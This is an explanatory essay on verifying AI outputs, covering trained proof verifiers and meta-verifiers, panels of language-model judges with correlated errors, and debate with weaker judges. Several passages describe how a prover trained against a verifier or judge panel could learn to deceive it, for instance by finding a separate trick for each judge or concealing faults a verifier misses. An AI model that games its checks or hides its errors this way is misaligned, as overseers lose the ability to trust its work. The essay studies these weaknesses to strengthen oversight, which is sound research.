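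A simpler method, asking Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and keeping only the unanimous answers, gave 91.5% accuracy on 72% of questions. Deliberation with Haiku was less accurate but needed only about three model calls per question, not eight. The two methods made somewhat different mistakes. On the 54% of questions where both were confident, 96.3% of answers were right.

These figures assume an honest prover that defends the answer it thinks best. In two stress tests, Zhang and colleagues told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defenses. But they only instructed the prover to deceive. Unlike OpenAI's sneaky prover, it was not trained to find deceptions that worked.

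### What a failed attack is worth

If an attacker trains against a verifier for 8,000 steps and never fools it, the verifier may have no weakness that this attacker could use, or the attacker may have failed to find one. Lyu and colleagues' verifiers had known flaws that no policy exploited in runs without planted examples. Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that the verifiers were sound.

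A longer search provides more evidence. If a million independent attempts to fool the verifier all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million of the prover's attempts would succeed. Ten million failures lower that limit to about three in ten million. But like any false-accept rate, the limit holds only for the prover that was tested.

Kirchner and colleagues' better reply is to require soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one, because people would use those models' answers. Suppose an attacker starts from the same weights as the model in use and trains against the verifier for much longer. If the attacker still can't fool the verifier on purpose, the model in use is unlikely to do so by accident. This seems the strongest case for the method, but it depends on training bringing out the attacker's full capability, which Lyu and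 colleagues' results give reason to doubt. Developers would also have to repeat the attack whenever they changed the prover.

More search also requires more labels. For a word problem, a program can compare the final number with the known answer using almost no compute. For legal advice, an expert would have to decide whether each answer that passed was wrong, and a good deceiver would make that decision slow and unreliable. Adversarial training is therefore easiest on tasks that already have an exact check, which least need a neural verifier.

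## Checking the verifier with a second trained verifier

A proof written for human readers often has no final number to compare with an answer key, and no kernel can check it until someone translates it into a formal language. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that both writes and grades such proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained a verifier to score proofs, then a second to check the first one's reasons.

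### Learning to grade from experts

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website with an archive of mathematics contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, revising each one several times because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
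- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis listing any faults and ends with a score. Its reward in reinforcement learning was R_format × R_score. R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required template and 0 otherwise. R_score is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the score an expert gave the proof.

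This reward doesn't depend on the list of faults. Suppose a proof goes from ax = bx to a = b without ruling out x = 0, and an expert gives it 0.5. The verifier also gives it 0.5, but reports that an induction has no base case, when the base case is in the first line. The verifier still gets the full reward of 1, the same as if it had found the real gap.

An invented fault doesn't help a prover repair its proof. It also suggests that the verifier based its correct score on something else, such as vague wording. A policy trained against that verifier could learn to write less vaguely without fixing the actual gap in the proof.

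### What the second verifier checks

To fix this, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It gives an analysis 0 if none of the listed faults is real and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the analysis has errors of wording or a score that doesn't fit the faults. This rating, R_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

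R_format × R_score × R_meta

For a proof that experts scored 0, a correctly formatted analysis could earn the following:

| Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, lists a real fatal fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, lists one real fault and one invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, lists only an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 1, lists no faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |

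In the last row, the verifier accepts a worthless proof, and the meta-verifier still gives the verifier's analysis full marks. The meta-verifier's instructions require this "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof, because it judges only the faults that an analysis reports. This helps completeness by protecting correct proofs from invented objections, but it doesn't catch faults that the verifier missed. Only R_score penalizes missed faults, and only if the label is correct.

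The meta-verifier can still help soundness indirectly. If fault reports are reliable, a developer can reject a proof when a few analyses find a fault, even if most find none.

After this training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a validation set, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured that quality, and its ratings were also part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Reporting fewer faults would also have raised the ratings, but the unchanged score accuracy makes a large shift of that kind unlikely. Expert grading of a sample of the new analyses would have been a better test, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

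Shao and colleagues also trained the improved verifier on both sets of expert grades, so that one network could do the jobs of both verifiers.

### A prover that grades itself

At first, the prover's reward was only the verifier's score for its proof. But when Shao and colleagues prompted the prover to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults.

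Practice at solving problems doesn't reliably teach a model to check solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own answers. They then tested how often each model correctly judged solutions by a different model:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
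|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The largest model did learn to check almost as well by solving problems, so the difference may shrink as models get larger. Chen and colleagues had an easier task than DeepSeek because a program could label each answer by comparing it with the known correct answer.

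DeepSeek's prover had to add an assessment of its own proof, in the same format as the verifier's analyses. If the format was right, its reward became 0.76 × (score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the assessment). The assessment score is high if the prover's grade is close to the verifier's and the faults it lists are real. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a prover that reports the fatal fault gets 0.24, and one that rates its proof perfect gets 0.

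Shao and colleagues intended this to reward honesty, but it does so only when the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal fault and gives the proof a score of 1. A prover that also misses the fault, or conceals it, can earn the full reward of 1. A prover that correctly reports the fault and grades its own proof 0 gets only 0.76.

### Labels without people

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier analyze each proof several times, to point out possible faults for the human graders. Then they automated the labelling:

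1. The verifier analyzes the proof n times.
2. The model checks each analysis that reports faults m times, acting as meta-verifier. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses gave the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes its label.
4. If no analysis found a legitimate fault, the label is 1.
5. In any other case, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

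In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure for the agreement.

They had two reasons to expect it to work. First, running more analyses makes it more likely that at least one finds a fault. If each has an independent 5% chance of noticing it, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is about 4%. Second, confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Someone told to look at the division by x only needs to check whether x can be zero.

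There is no such shortcut for confirming that a proof has no faults. If the verifier never notices a certain kind of mistake, all 64 analyses will miss it, as would any larger number, and the proof will be labelled 1. The verifier is then trained on that label, so an analysis that did notice the mistake and scored the proof 0 would earn no reward. Automatic labelling can therefore make the verifier better at catching mistakes it sometimes notices, while reinforcing its failure to notice those it always misses.

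### Where the human labels stop

The chain of judges, each needing a better judge to check it, ends here with experts. They scored the first sample of proofs, graded the analyses used to train the meta-verifier, and helped label new proofs until the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report the number of problems (17,503), but not how many labels the experts produced or how often two experts agreed. The labels cover contest mathematics, and the first ones cover proofs by a model not optimized for theorem proving. In later rounds, graders worked with faults the verifier had identified, which saves time but may have led them to miss errors that it missed.

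The training data can't show whether the verifier's judgment still holds for proofs harder than any the experts labelled. The best evidence comes from recent competitions. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the faults it had listed, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs.

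| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The proofs for all 20 solved problems had passed all 64 analyses. On the other four problems, the model "typically" identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is much stronger evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because people made the final judgment. But "typically" allows for exceptions, so a wrong proof may have passed all 64 analyses. Even if none did, a sample of only 20 is compatible with up to about 14% of accepted proofs being wrong on problems like these.

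Another result has no such outside check. DeepSeekMath-V2 did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but DeepSeek's final verifier judged the proofs, by a majority of eight analyses. DeepSeek's prover had trained against versions of that verifier and the other two models had not, so the comparison favors DeepSeek's model.

DeepSeek's prover and verifier are also closely related. In each round, the prover started from the verifier's weights, and from the second round the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier as large as its prover, the verifier didn't become harder to fool. DeepSeek's prover wasn't trained to deceive, but the verifier may well miss the same mistakes that the prover misses in its own proofs.

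### Smaller verifiers and better prompts

A developer who can't train a dedicated verifier might use an ordinary language model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested two frontier models and four smaller open ones on olympiad-level proofs graded by human experts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected. They also had each model judge each proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed.

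Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were up to 25% less consistent than the frontier models. A developer who chooses a smaller verifier mostly loses soundness, because the smaller models accepted incorrect proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models.

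Naik and colleagues studied how verifiers came to accept flawed proofs. Sometimes a verifier repeated the faulty reasoning and endorsed it. In other cases it supplied the missing argument itself and credited it to the proof. The second error is hard to correct by training on scores alone, because the verifier's own argument may be sound.

They then used Claude Code, a programming agent, to search for prompts that would avoid these errors. One of the prompts uses the second habit by telling the verifier to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The search produced 12 prompts with which GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models, found all but a few of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest single prompt, it found 108.

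Another model call compared the verifier's answer with a description of the real error, to check that the verifier had found that error and not invented one. This is the meta-verifier's task, but having a reference description makes it easier. However, GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions, using a correct proof and a grading rubric, and people inspected only 15 of them.

The specialized prompts were too strict to use alone, and some rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore combined the verdicts from seven specialized prompts with those from five runs of a general prompt, accepting a proof if at least eight of the 12 were favorable. On one dataset this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which repeated verdicts agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

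These gains needed no training, so the smaller models must already have been able to find many of the faults they missed. That suggests varying the prompt in DeepSeek's automatic labelling, which repeats the same instructions n times. A different prompt might reveal a fault that 64 identical requests all miss. But changing the prompt can also make a verifier worse. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mostly because the model rejected correct proofs.

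### When the experts disagree

Mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof has a gap by looking at the step in question. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build a similar test for proposals in AI safety research, where expert opinion is the only reference available.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated them from 1 to 5. Four of the ten rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the pair who had discussed them separately.

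At first they agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. Each label is the preference of one confident researcher who had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

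The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. The rest were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

Some of the errors were systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Models were given the researchers' rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs.

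A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued that neither side had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. More time might well help with the 17% of disagreements that arose because someone had misread a proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

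A meta-verifier would be little help with questions that experts disagree about. In mathematics, experts can agree on whether a reported fault is real even when they find it hard to spot one themselves. But if a verifier objects that a proposed technique won't generalize, researchers disagree about whether the objection is correct, so the labels for training the second verifier would be as unreliable as those for the first.

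Running the experiment can settle some of these disagreements. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems on which every attempt ends in a measurable result. The best model, Opus 5.5, designed experiments efficiently enough to match the best human expert on each task with less than half as much computation. Measuring this did not require anyone to agree on whether the model's ideas looked promising. On TASTE, by contrast, a model with better judgment than the ten researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with their labels.

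## A panel of nine language-model judges

Developers who don't want to train a second verifier can ask several existing models for a verdict and take the majority. If models from different companies make different mistakes, most of the panel should be right even when one judge is wrong.

Majority voting works very well when the judges are independent. If each of nine judges is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, the majority is still right 73% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows, provided the voters are independent and do better than chance.

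Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine models from seven companies provided about as much information as two independent judges would. On most tests, the panel was less accurate than its best member.

### Counting effective votes

Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. If one judge's error has variance v, the share of n judges who are wrong has variance

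v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent judges, the variance is v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose combined vote would be equally noisy:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli takes this formula from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to calculate the effective size of a sample whose members resemble one another. On one of Kohli's tests the correlation r was 0.44, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.2, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1/r, or about 2.3.

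The formula assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated. Kohli checked this with another estimate, which divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. On the main test, this gave 2.16 votes, compared with 2.18 from the formula.

### Nine models and a hundred people

The panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On the MNLI and SNLI tests, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. On AlphaNLI, it chose the better of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tests, and their majority label served as the reference judgment. On a fourth test, RewardBench, each judge chose the better of two chatbot answers. Kohli used 1,000 items from each test.

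| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation. On the three language tests, each simulated judge made the same kinds of error as its real counterpart, at the same rates on easy, medium and hard items, but independently of the other simulated judges.

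On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the right answers. A judge picked at random from the nine would have averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. Kohli notes that an earlier study favorable to panels had compared them with the average judge.

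Some of the errors are also debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the collection that people disagreed on most. But the judges had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity can't be the main explanation. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same tests. That estimate may be too high, because it treats people's labels as independent draws and so misses any bias that people share.

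Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Naik and colleagues found that varied prompts improve a proof verifier. The two findings are compatible because Naik and colleagues gave each run a different job, while Kohli gave all nine judges the same new prompt.

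### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Engineers had the same hope for software. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority result. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways turned signals red if two programs disagreed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and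 compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Each of the 27 programs failed on less than 1% of the inputs; 23 succeeded on more than 99.9%, and six never failed. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if each program had failed on 1% of inputs, eight would fail together only about once in five billion inputs if their failures were independent.

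Knight and Leveson had suspected this, because people who work separately on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts, such as boundary conditions, so their errors aren't independent. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been difficult.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later work by Hatton showed that several versions may still improve reliability even if their failures are correlated.

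The improvement is hard to measure when the programs are very reliable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. For example, two independent programs that each fail once in a million runs would fail together once in a trillion, too rarely for anyone to confirm by testing.

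The same question now applies to programs written by language models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that most research measures whether such code is correct or how varied it looks, but neither shows whether different versions fail together.

### Which models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

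Models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were more accurate. The size of these effects varied by leaderboard. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement, while the predicted rate rose from about 60% to 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.

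Some pairs agreed for no known reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced a connection.

The link with accuracy could partly come from mistakes in the answer key, where two accurate models would both choose the right answer and be marked wrong. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend. It sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. Agreement, corrected for the amount expected from accuracy alone, was higher in the more accurate groups. The increase was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of it.

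Shared errors also bias a judge's scores. When Qwen2.5-72B graded written answers without an answer key, it marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues found this preference for similar models in all nine judges they tested, even after controlling for accuracy. Replacing a judge that favors its own answers with a similar model therefore removes only part of the bias.

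### Answers that fool every judge

The average correlation doesn't show how often all the judges fail at once. Suppose every judge gets the same 5% of answers wrong and the judges err independently on the rest, with each judge's overall accuracy still at 80%. Nine judges then give a correct majority about 94% of the time, compared with 98% if all their errors were independent. Adding more judges cannot raise that above 95%.

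Voting can help even when a panel has few effective votes. The panel in this example has only about 3.4, but it is far more accurate than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling product data, combined 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36. That gave it about 2.6 effective votes, and the panel still did better than every individual judge.

Correlations between pairs can't settle how well a panel performs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, makes this point with a proof, but a small example is enough. Take three judges who are each wrong half the time, with zero correlation between any two:

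- In one case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the items, and exactly one is wrong on each of the others. The majority is right 75% of the time.
- In the other case, nobody is wrong on a quarter of the items, and exactly two are wrong on each of the others. The majority is right 25% of the time.

Chen measured joint failure directly, using models that answer questions rather than judge answers. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2%. The exact figure is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but no vote or choice among the models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong. Likewise, no panel can reject a flawed proof that all its judges accept, however it counts their votes.

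The format of a question also matters. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, every model failed on ten. Some of the successes on multiple-choice questions were presumably lucky guesses, so a test with few options can make a large group of models look more diverse than it is. (A panel of five language models graded the free answers, so a few of the ten failures could be grading errors that those models share.)

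### Does a different family help?

Choosing judges from different model families did little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. The average correlation between judges from the same family was only about 0.05 higher than between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

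Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not help much. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share of false claims that two independent judges would both accept, and choosing judges from different model families doesn't reduce it. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36. Both judges then accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but making each judge slightly more accurate, so that it accepts 17% of false claims, reduces it to 8.0%.

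They tested 15 open models from five families, mostly using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. Two of the families contained a single, less accurate model, which made the cross-family pairs look worse, but leaving those families out gave at most a one-point improvement.

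Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, reached a more favorable conclusion about using models from different families. They had 37 models solve problems and check one another's solutions on nine sets of tasks. For each pair of solver and verifier, they calculated how much more often the accepted solutions were right than the solver's solutions overall. For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, 87% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 27 points. If the verifier instead accepts 50% of wrong solutions, the gain is 13 points.

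Verifiers from a different family gave the largest gains, and models checking their own work gave the smallest. The more a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's, the more wrong ones the verifier accepted. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' solutions but worse at checking their own. This may be because such models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its solutions, compared with 1–2% for older models.

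Gorbett and colleagues measured whether two models accept the same fixed claim, which neither model had written. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the wrong solutions came from a solver that had missed its own errors, and a closely related verifier is likely to miss them too. Using a different family therefore seems more valuable when choosing a verifier for a particular prover than when adding a judge to an existing panel. Part of Lu and colleagues' result may simply reflect that, for the strongest verifiers, the other families include weaker solvers, whose accuracy has more room to improve.

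The benefit was also larger for logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it.

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the weaker judges sometimes outvote the better one. Chen found this effect in practice. Across all 455 ways to choose three models from 15, voting was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three on hard questions.

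The usual solution is to give better judges more weight. If judges err independently, give only yes-or-no verdicts, and are each equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). That gives the 90% judge a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so the weaker pair can no longer outvote it, though enough weak judges still can if they agree.

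Kohli tried three ways of weighting votes:

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from measured accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene, which needs no labels | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights that also account for correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

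Weighting the judges by accuracy made almost no difference, perhaps because their accuracies were too similar for the weights to differ much. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree. It assumes that their errors are independent given the right answer, so it can mistake judges that share a bias for reliable ones. Accounting for correlations between the judges' errors helped on three of the four tests and hurt on the other, and estimating those correlations requires labelled data.

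Kohli concludes that no weighting can make up for information the judges don't have. That seems right for items that all nine judges get wrong, but on MNLI these were only 51 of the 280 items the majority got wrong. At least one judge was right on each of the other 229, so a better method could in principle recover some of them. Kohli cites one method, CARE, but didn't test it. CARE models the influences that judges share, and it reduced errors in combining judges' scores by up to 25%.

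Voting works best among judges of similar accuracy that fail on different items. Chen took three models from a group with similar accuracy and compared their vote with a vote among three answers from the best model. The three models' vote was 2.7 points more accurate on average. The advantage was smaller, and not statistically significant, on mathematics problems where the models' errors were more correlated.

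### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring any of these correlations requires items with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the answers. They give both judges two opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false. The paired claims alone could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false. They can't reveal a case where both judges accept the false claim in a pair and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. A judge trained to be consistent would make mostly this kind of error, so the test becomes less useful as judges improve.

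### A prover that looks for shared errors

These studies measured errors on ordinary questions, claims and answers. A prover that trains against a panel, or searches for answers that pass it, can find errors that almost never occur in such a test.

Suppose each of nine judges accepts 1% of ordinary wrong answers, almost independently, but one wrong answer in 100,000 has a property that fools them all. The average correlation is then about 0.001, and the formula gives 8.9 effective votes out of nine. A policy that writes 256 wrong answers per training step would produce, on average, one answer with that property about every 400 steps. If training then rewards the property until every answer has it, the panel accepts everything the policy writes. The measured correlation was accurate only for the answers the policy wrote before training.

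A prover could fool all nine judges even if they shared no weakness. The false Collatz disproof passed two Lean checkers by exploiting an unrelated bug in each. In the same way, a prover could look for a different trick for each judge and combine them in one answer. If each trick takes 1,000 attempts to find, a prover that can look for them one at a time needs about 9,000 attempts, compared with about 10²⁷ if it had to find all nine at once by chance.

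The amount of feedback the prover gets therefore matters. If the reward is the average of the nine scores, an answer that fools one more judge gets a slightly higher reward, and the prover can learn the tricks one by one. If the reward is 1 only when all nine judges accept, an answer that fools only eight gets no reward. But requiring unanimity reduces completeness, as repeating a fallible check does.

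Training can also make errors cluster across answers. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model write eight answers to each mathematics problem and scored them with rule-based verifiers. A verifier's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so by the same formula eight verdicts were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation may partly reflect how hard each problem was. Because the answers are alike, adding more verifiers wouldn't remove the clustering.

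None of the panel studies trained a prover to fool the judges, as OpenAI's researchers did with a single verifier. A direct test would be to train a prover against the panel and count the training steps until the whole panel accepts wrong answers. Comparing that count with the count for the panel's best judge alone would show how much protection the other eight add.

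## Weaker models judging debates between stronger ones

Panels of judges work poorly when the judges miss the same errors, and the most capable models tend to share the most errors. Another proposal is to have a clearly weaker model make the final judgment on a stronger model's work. Some safety plans rely on weaker models as monitors.

People give two reasons for trusting a weaker model. They expect it to be less able to deceive its developers, because carrying out a hidden plan takes skill. They can also test it more thoroughly, because it takes little compute to run and people can still label tasks at the limit of its ability.

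Neither reason shows that a weak model judges well. A model too weak to plan a deception can still accept a flawed proof because it can't follow the argument. When Naik and colleagues compared verifiers, the smaller models accepted incorrect proofs more often than the frontier models did. Thorough testing doesn't show that the model judges well either, because the tests contain work that people can label, while the judge has to check a stronger model's work. Iyengar found that a strong model's wrong programs passed the same unit tests far more often than a weak model's did. A weak judge therefore needs help, which in a debate comes from the strong models themselves.

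### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (2018) describes a game with two debaters and a judge:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole transcript and picks a winner.

The debate is zero-sum, and training makes each debater better at winning. After training, people can use a debater's first answer without holding a debate. The hope is that the model gives true answers because false ones lost debates during training.

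Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of one model that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number and never reads the rest of the code.

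### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The formal argument for this claim comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

Suppose a computation takes a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one. Debater A claims the computation ends with the answer "yes", and debater B disagrees.

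1. A writes down what the computer's memory supposedly contained at the halfway point.
2. B chooses which half to dispute.
3. A writes down the memory contents in the middle of that half, B chooses again, and so on.
4. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

If A's claim is true, A can report the real memory contents every time, so both halves are always correct and B's choice doesn't matter. If the claim is false, at least one half contains an error, whatever A writes. B can keep choosing a half with an error until the judge has only a single false step to check.

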